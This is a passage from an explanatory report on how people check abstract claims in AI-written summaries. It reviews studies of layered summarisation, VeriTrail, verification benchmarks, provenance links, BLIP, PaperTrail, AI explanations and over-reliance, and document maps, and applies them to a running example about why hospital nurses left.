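Another approach is to break up the writing instead of the finished claim. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels this way:

1. Cut the book into short passages, about 200 on average.
2. Summarise each passage, using the summaries of earlier passages as context.
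3. Join 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarise them.
4. Keep joining and summarising until one summary is left, which usually makes four layers in all.

Raters judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting judgements of whole-book summaries from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. A person can also check an isolated fact in the final summary by tracing it back through the layers of summaries to the original passage.

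The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, and two people read each book in full. Readers gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. The model's full-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single layer, because errors from every layer ended up in the final summary.

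Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of getting a given fact wrong. After four layers, the chance that the fact is still right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If a rater catches and corrects 80% of the errors in each layer, the chance of error per layer falls to 1%, and the chance that the fact is still right after four layers rises to about 96%. Checking layer by layer therefore works well for a fact that came from one passage.

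Breaking a claim into parts works less well when the claim describes a pattern. Suppose the hospital's model summarises each interview, combines those summaries into group summaries, and writes the final summary from those. Twelve nurses criticised managers, often angrily, so each of the first two steps keeps 90% of the criticisms. Eight nurses said in passing that they trusted their managers, and each step keeps only half of those remarks.

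| | Critical nurses | Trusting nurses |
|---|---|---|
| In the transcripts | 12 | 8 |
| In the interview summaries | 10.8 | 4 |
| In the group summaries | 9.7 | 2 |

The input to the final summary describes about ten critical nurses and two trusting ones, so Claim C looks much more plausible than it should. Yet a rater could reasonably approve every summary along the way, because leaving out one passing remark from an interview is hardly a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in novels, where small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they form a major theme.

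Looking at one passage at a time can also make a wrong interpretation look right. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the model's summary called it a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows it was an invitation to dance. A rater who had only that passage could easily have made the same mistake.

The researchers would have liked raters to consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but the models of the time could process too little text at once, and consulting the original would have made the raters' task harder. Newer models can process a whole novel, but systems still summarise very large collections of documents in layers.

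### Tracing a claim back through the layers

VeriTrail, another Microsoft tool, checks a finished summary by working back through the layers to the source. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe the procedure, which starts with claims that Claimify has extracted from the summary:

1. Split the claim into smaller parts, to help find evidence.
2. Search the texts directly beneath the summary for sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any part of it, is true or false.
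3. Judge whether this evidence supports the *whole* claim.
4. If it does, or if the evidence is inconclusive, repeat the search in the texts that the evidence came from. If it doesn't, search everything beneath the texts already examined, in case the first search missed something.
5. Stop on reaching the source, or after a chosen number of failed checks in a row.

Judging a claim as a whole preserves the link between its parts. One example is the claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. VeriTrail splits this claim into the acquisitions and their purpose, but accepts it only if the evidence supports both. That might require three texts, two that each report one acquisition and a third that describes the company's strategy.

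The VeriTrail tests used 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table compares VeriTrail with two simpler methods. All the results come from models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Method | Unsupported book claims caught | Book claims flagged correctly | Unsupported news claims caught | News claims flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
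| VeriTrail, stopping after one failed check | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% |
| Fifteen retrieved passages | 70% | 40% | 57% | 66% |
| Whole source given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 34% | 70% | 29% |

The "flagged correctly" columns show how many of the claims a method rejected were unsupported. Stopping after one failed check catches most unsupported claims, but over half of the book claims it flags are supported. That may be acceptable if a person reviews every flagged claim.

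VeriTrail also estimates where an error began. It traced about a third of the unsupported book claims it caught to the final summary and two thirds to earlier layers. Somebody who compared the final summary only with the layer beneath it would have approved most of these claims, because that layer contained the same error. The estimate comes from a few dozen claims, and nobody checked the locations by hand.

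The results probably overstate how well VeriTrail would handle interpretations, because Claimify had already removed many of them. Some of the remaining ones still caused problems. For example, VeriTrail wrongly rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. It found all three stories, but the connections between them were subtle and scattered through the book.

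It might reject a true version of Claim C for the same reason. VeriTrail instructs the model to set aside evidence with more than one reasonable reading, unless one reading is more convincing. The model could therefore set aside a nurse's remark that she "stopped reporting things", even if twenty other nurses said something similar and the remarks together were persuasive.

### What checking benchmarks test

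Automatic checkers often score well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but most benchmarks involve little interpretation. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, explain its verdicts on about 30,400 claims from nine widely used datasets. They analysed the 24,100 explanations whose verdicts matched the dataset's.

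The most common strategy by far was to find a passage that matched the claim directly. In one example, the document contained the claim, a sentence about cleaning before a medical procedure, word for word. Combining evidence from several places was much rarer overall, although about half the cases in one set of news summaries required it. Checking a series of steps was the rarest, at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset.

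A checker can therefore score highly by matching passages and still be poor at judging Claim C. Matching can fail even on a simple fact, as when one specialised checker rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F.

The analysis may make the benchmarks look easier than they are. It left out the roughly one in five claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the dataset, and these may have needed harder reasoning. Another model might also have explained its verdicts differently.

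Even when a benchmark claim combines evidence, a model can reach the correct verdict through weak reasoning. One claim was that, according to customer reviews, a restaurant's food was subpar. In its explanation, the model cited one review calling the food "horrible" and another criticising the broth, and concluded that the reviews confirmed the claim without weighing these against any favourable reviews.

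### Where checking medical answers fails

Checkers do much worse when the claims come from long answers to open questions. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on answers about mental health and pregnancy. The system split each answer into claims, retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30 million, and had a language model judge whether the passages supported the claim.

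Clinicians had confirmed factual errors in 86 sentences. With the best search method and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the system caught only 26% of them. The same combination caught 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a benchmark of short scientific claims written by experts.

Huang and colleagues then sorted the failures into problems with the evidence and problems with the judge's reasoning. To be fully useful, a passage had to be about the right subject and the right group of patients, come from a reliable source, directly support or contradict the claim, and include enough context. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method met all these conditions, and only 27% matched the claim's scope exactly. A mismatched passage might report a drug's effects in adults generally when the claim was about pregnant women.

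GPT-5.4's reasoning looked much better. Another AI model found no fault in 89% of its explanations. The most common fault was drawing too strong a conclusion, such as treating evidence that didn't contradict a claim as if it refuted it. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, caught more of the errors (35%), but only 64% of its explanations were free of faults, so some of its correct verdicts were probably luck.

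GPT-5.4 caught the same share of errors when it produced eight times as much reasoning. Searching Google instead of the medical collection reduced the share to between 15% and 17%. A medical version of one model caught only 16% of errors, though that was twice as many as the general version caught.

The clinicians' judgements were uncertain too. Clinicians originally flagged 225 sentences. When five of them reviewed the flags, they decided that 139 of the sentences contained no factual error, though 37 of those 139 left something out. The reviewers had seen the AI judges' verdicts, which may have drawn them towards the same answers and made the system look better than it was.

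The hospital's search would be easier because all its evidence is in forty transcripts, but a nurse's criticism of her manager still wouldn't show why she left.

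## Interfaces that help people check abstract content

Even with automatic checkers, people still have to judge some claims themselves, and how well they do this depends partly on what the interface shows them. Some interfaces find the passages a claim is based on. Others show the evidence for and against it, or how a whole collection of documents relates to a summary. Researchers have mostly tested these interfaces on claims with definite answers, so the results apply only partly to Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management.

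### Links from a phrase to its source

A *provenance link* connects a piece of AI output to the source passages behind it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) presents an interface with such links for individual phrases. It shows a summary beside its source and highlights the matching source passage when the reader points at a phrase in the summary. A phrase with no link may have no basis in the source.

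GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, wrote each summary, split it into claims, and then looked for a passage to match each claim. The links therefore show where a claim might have support, but not how the model came to write it. Clinicians reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. The other 18 had small differences in meaning. For example, one linked "sore throat and cough" to rhinopharyngitis, an illness that often but not always causes both.

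Twenty people then answered questions about patients' medical notes, half of them with links. In the first part of the study, the summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had really made. People with links answered 70% of the questions correctly and took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes for people without links. Their confidence didn't reliably differ, even though people without links were usually wrong.

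The gap is large partly because the questions were meant to be tricky, and an answer counted as correct only if the person picked every correct option. When experts had verified the summaries, people scored 90% with links and 75% without, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

The errors in the study either contradicted the note or went beyond it, and a link could lead the reader close to the problem. More general claims are harder to check with links. In one of the paper's illustrations, a summary describes a physical examination as "mostly normal apart from an abnormal heart sound". The heart sound links to a single phrase in the note. To check "mostly normal", the reader has to read all the findings, including a blood pressure of 148/74, which doctors usually consider high, and decide whether any of them matter. Links could highlight every finding, but the reader would still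 have to make that judgement.

*Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* (Zewe, 2024) describes SymGen, a tool from MIT that has the model cite its source as it writes. The user supplies a table, such as the statistics from a basketball game. Where the text needs a value from the table, the model writes the name of the cell, and a simple program copies in the contents. This prevents copying errors, but the model can still name the wrong cell, and a checker may not notice. People in a user study checked text about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods.

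The 2024 version worked only with tables, so the hospital would first have to put its interviews into a table. In the summary, the number in "23 of 40 mentioned night shifts" would have a link, but the words "mainly because" would not. A reader could tell from the missing link that the model had supplied those words itself, but not whether they were right.

### The fewest sentences that give the same answer

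An accurate link can still omit something the answer depends on. To detect this, BLIP, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, checks whether the model can reach the same answer from the linked sentences alone.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, define the test as follows. A model *L* reads a text *T* and answers a question *Q*, so its answer is *A* = *L*(*T*, *Q*). A selection of sentences *P* from the text passes if *L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *A*. The selection is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences would change the answer. In its basic form, BLIP finds a minimal selection in three steps:

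1. Divide the text into 20 blocks and rank them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer.
2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until it repeats its original answer.
3. Try removing sentences from those blocks, and leave out any that the model doesn't need, until it needs all that remain.

Asking a model to name its own evidence is much less reliable than using BLIP, which keeps only selections that reproduce the model's answer. Across five sets of questions, the sentences GPT-4o picked reproduced its answer about 74% of the time. BLIP's selections averaged between 3% and 11% of the text, and finding them cost little more than answering the question.

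BLIP suits questions like one that Lin and colleagues took from a project on police records, where journalists needed the names of officers who had used force. One file ran to 35 pages, and the project had over 3,500 cases. In a study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search results. They judged that BLIP had given the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search results. The study didn't measure how many wrong answers people caught.

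Even a name can require interpretation. One of BLIP's passages listed a man under details of the use of force as both the "involved officer" and the "reporting officer", so it was unclear whether he had used force himself.

Lin and colleagues warn that a minimal selection becomes less useful when an answer depends on weighing a whole set of items. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but a model shown only the number 3 could give the same answer.

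The same thing could happen with Claim C. Suppose a model reads all forty interviews and answers that staff left because they had lost trust in management. If it would give the same answer after reading one sentence from one angry nurse, BLIP would present that sentence as the evidence. It would drop everything else, including statements from the eight nurses who said they trusted their managers, because the model didn't need them to repeat its answer. BLIP can also look for several separate selections, but each would be a set of sentences that leads to the same answer, so a reviewer could read them all without seeing any evidence against it.

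### Passages or an AI explanation

Readers still have to judge the relevant passages once they have them, and many systems offer an AI-written explanation to help. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared such explanations with passages and with the full source.

Their 162 participants each judged 15 answers about three news articles on endangered animals. For each article, an AI system had filled in five fields: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the main finding was, and what actions the article recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had the same AI system write plausible false answers, then edited them to match the style of the correct ones.

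One third of the participants had the full article, another third had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the rest had an explanation written by an AI model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
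| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

Overall accuracy didn't reliably differ between the groups, but people with explanations caught far fewer of the errors. The calculation uses the difference between acceptance and accuracy. If people accept a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

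acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3(2*b* − 1). For people with explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *b* is about 0.6, meaning they accepted roughly six in ten of the wrong answers.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of checking when most answers are correct. If the AI system had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the group with explanations would have missed most of the errors. It would still have had the highest share of correct judgements, at about 95%, compared with 90% for the group with the full article and 84% for the group with the passages.

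This is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong output because it came from an AI or looked convincing. Irons and colleagues probably made it worse by the way they set up the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so anyone who believed this had good reason to trust the explanation. But they had asked the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model that really looked for errors might have helped people more.

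Research on fact-checking has found something similar. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a model's explanation supported the claims.

Irons and colleagues tested whether complexity mattered by comparing two groups of fields. They counted the location and the technology as simple, and the threats, main finding and recommended actions as "synthesized", because those answers were lists or summaries. On simple answers, people were about equally accurate whatever material they were given. On synthesized answers, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article, and they accepted many more answers. People with three passages also scored lower than those with the full article, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. The group with three passages tended to reject synthesized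 answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm them.

These comparisons were exploratory. The synthesized answers were also less abstract than the label suggests. One article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The false version of its main finding was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. A reader who found the right paragraph could reject the false version by comparing the numbers. Explanations might mislead people even more about an interpretation, which they couldn't check against numbers in the source, but the experiment didn't test that.

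Three paragraphs may also be a good share of one short article, but they would be a tiny part of forty interviews.

### Claims set beside evidence

An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues also suggests that people judge a model's answers better with sources than with explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones (cited in *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026).

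PaperTrail is an interface for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. It splits the model's answer and the papers into short claims, then looks for pairs that mean the same thing. Teal cards show claims from the papers that also appear in the answer, each with its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much the answer covered. Most other interfaces start from the words of the answer, so they can't show what is missing from it.

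Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with links to source passages to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words each. One draft compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
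| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use (average rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the model but did not reliably change their confidence or how much they edited its drafts. People also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Lack of time explains part of this, because correcting a draft, unlike doubting it, requires reading the papers. Participants had about twenty minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another asked questions to verify the draft but made no edits.

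The measure of editing may also have hidden some good corrections. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people added, removed or replaced, ignoring very common words. Changing "mainly" to "partly" would barely change the score, while restyling three accurate paragraphs would change it a lot. The study therefore shows that people changed about the same amount of text with each interface, but not how many errors they fixed.

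PaperTrail's claim matching also works poorly for Claim C. No single nurse can say why the others left, so none of the interviews contains an equivalent claim. The system would find no match whether Claim C was true or false. It might instead match Claim C to one nurse's statement that "nobody here trusts management any more", which would make one person's opinion look like confirmation.

The red cards could be more useful, since they could show statements from the nurses who trusted their managers if the summary left those out. But any summary of forty interviews leaves out nearly everything, so PaperTrail shows only the omitted statements that are relevant to the user's question. A reviewer who asked "Why did staff distrust management?" might never see the eight nurses' statements, but would have a better chance of seeing them after asking "Why did staff leave?" or "What did nurses think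 of their managers?"

### Maps of the whole collection

A list of quotations can't easily give the overview needed to check a claim about the whole collection. Summary Verification Space, a system from Virginia Tech, places the source documents on a map beside the summary. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of map with a plain list.

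The first map arranges documents by how they match the summary. Documents that closely match any sentence are further to the left, and documents that match early sentences are higher up. The vertical position is an average of the sentence numbers, weighted by match strength. For example, a document that matches the first sentence with a strength of 0.8 and the third with a strength of 0.2 has a position of 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is near the top.

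The second map places documents with similar content close together, regardless of the order of the summary. It puts each sentence of the summary near the documents that match it best. In one example, the collection had 30 business articles and 30 science articles. The summary's sentences appeared mainly among the business articles, far from a group of 26 documents about dark matter and high-speed jet engines. A reader could see at once that the summary had largely left out a major subject.

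Eighteen people each used the list and both maps, with a different set of 60 news articles each time, and answered ten questions per set. All three versions had the same links, highlights and AI-written verdicts on the claims, so the study tested only how the documents were arranged.

| | List | Map that follows the summary | Map of similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
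| Minutes | 12.25 | 8.24 | 10.68 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 6.31 | 6.24 |
| Mental effort (average rating) | 4.11 | 2.17 | 2.83 |

Both maps clearly beat the list, but by amounts that varied greatly from task to task. The next table gives each map's accuracy advantage over the list, in percentage points, wherever the difference was statistically reliable.

| Task | Map that follows the summary | Map of similar documents |
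|---|---|---|
| Identify the topics in the documents | +72 | +78 |
| Estimate how many documents discuss a topic | +56 | +61 |
| Judge which topic the summary emphasises | – | +28 |
| Find the document most relevant to the summary | +33 | – |
| Find the document least relevant to the summary | +28 | – |
| Match documents and sentences (two tasks) | – | – |
| Find the documents behind a verdict | – | – |
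| Find the contradicted claim | – | +17 |
| Find the claim with no evidence either way | – | – |

More than half of the overall gain came from the first two tasks. The 17-point gain in finding a contradicted claim is weak evidence, because one such result could easily occur by chance among twenty comparisons. People using the map that follows the summary were also more confident about which documents a verdict was based on, but no more accurate.

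The maps may have made little difference to the last three tasks because participants already had the system's verdicts. The system had labeled each claim as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, or lacking enough evidence, so participants could probably find the contradicted claim by its label. The study doesn't show whether people would notice when a label was wrong.

The first two tasks are the most relevant to Claim C. To judge the word "mainly", a reviewer needs to know which reasons the nurses gave and how many gave each one. A map could show a large group of interviews about night shifts that the summary hardly mentions.

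It would probably work less well than with the news articles, though. Each collection in the study combined two very different subjects, such as crime and sport, which are easy to separate. Exit interviews from one hospital resemble one another, and a single nurse may talk about shifts, pay and her manager. A map can put her interview in only one place. If she spoke equally about shifts and managers, her interview might appear halfway between the two groups, where a reviewer could overlook it when counting either. Dividing each interview into passages would help, as long as the map also showed which passages came from the same nurse.

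### Showing the evidence against a claim

Summary Verification Space gives contrary evidence more prominence than the other systems do. In one of its examples, a sentence says that Hurricane Harvey grew quickly over warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 hurricane. The system splits the sentence into two claims. It finds one article that supports the first claim and another that contradicts the second, giving the storm's strength as Category 4. It then gives the sentence a mixed background colour and highlights the passages behind each verdict in context.

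That works well for a hurricane's category, because one reliable passage is enough to correct it. A nurse who trusted her manager is evidence against Claim C but doesn't refute it. Colouring her statement red and labelling the claim "contradicted" would overstate her evidence. A label such as "counts against" would be more accurate.

The number of passages on each side can mislead too. Two quotations for Claim C and two against would make the interviews look evenly divided, whatever the other nurses said. Readers need to know how many nurses each quotation represents and what the others talked about. For the same reason, showing only the most striking quotation from each side could mislead readers even more.

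Interfaces also differ in how they show the rest of the text. Summary Verification Space shrinks sentences it classifies as irrelevant into small placeholders. This saves space, but if the system misses a relevant remark, the reader will probably miss it too. Dimming the less important sentences instead would keep them legible, though the page would be longer. A reviewer could then read quickly through an interview and still come across "in the end I stopped reporting things", even if the system hadn't marked it as relevant to trust.

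An AI explanation can also make the case both for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues cite research suggesting that such explanations may reduce over-reliance, though they don't eliminate it. Their value depends on the strength of the opposing case, which may be weak if the model that wrote Claim C also selects the evidence against it. A separate search for rival explanations, such as night shifts or pay, would be safer because it wouldn't depend on what the first model treated as important.

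### Claim C on the screen

A good interface for the hospital would combine several of these features. It could show Claim C like this:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management." |
| Status | Inference by the model. No interview states this. |
| Meaning | For at least 21 of the forty nurses interviewed, lost trust was the chief reason for leaving. |
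| Counts | 12 criticised managers. 8 said they trusted managers. 23 mentioned night shifts. |
| Evidence for | The twelve criticisms, each in context. |
| Evidence against | The eight statements of trust, and passages in which nurses give another reason for leaving. |
| Unclear | Interview 17: "in the end I stopped reporting things." |
| Checked by | A named person, the transcripts they read, and the date. |

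Each count should link to a list of the nurses it includes, with their words, because a model may have done the counting and made mistakes. The reviewer should also be able to open the interviews that a count leaves out. If the model counted only explicit criticism, interview 17 would be among them, and the reviewer might decide to include that nurse.

The screen also needs to show how the groups overlap. Suppose that nine of the twelve critics also mentioned night shifts. Then three nurses criticised managers without mentioning shifts, while fourteen mentioned shifts without criticising managers. The separate counts of 12 and 23 don't show this overlap. A reviewer who saw it would know to read those nine interviews closely, because the two explanations compete most directly there.

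A reviewer can also use the counts to decide what to read next. Even if all twelve critics left chiefly because they had lost trust, Claim C is true on this reading only if at least nine of the other 28 nurses did too. The interface could pick ten of those 28 transcripts at random. If nine of the 28 nurses had left chiefly for that reason, the chance that the sample would include none of them is less than 1%. So if the reviewer finds that all ten nurses in the sample left chiefly for other reasons, Claim C is almost certainly wrong. At half an hour per transcript, this check would take five hours, compared with twenty for reading all forty.

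If any of the ten transcripts leaves the main reason unclear, the reviewer should mark it as ambiguous, because a forced yes or no would make the result look more certain than it is. The interface should also let the reviewer change the stated meaning of the claim. A reviewer who takes "mainly" to mean the most common reason, rather than the reason for a majority, needs different counts and would want to compare distrust with night shifts directly.

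The interface could still offer an AI explanation, but the CSIRO experiment is a reason to keep it hidden until the reviewer has read some passages and recorded a first judgement. Reading the explanation then might help them notice something they missed, and they could compare it with their own judgement.

The last line of the table names the person responsible for the claim, so that a manager who is about to lose their job because of it knows whom to ask. If nobody has checked the claim, the line should read "not checked", and the same words should appear beside Claim C wherever the summary repeats it.
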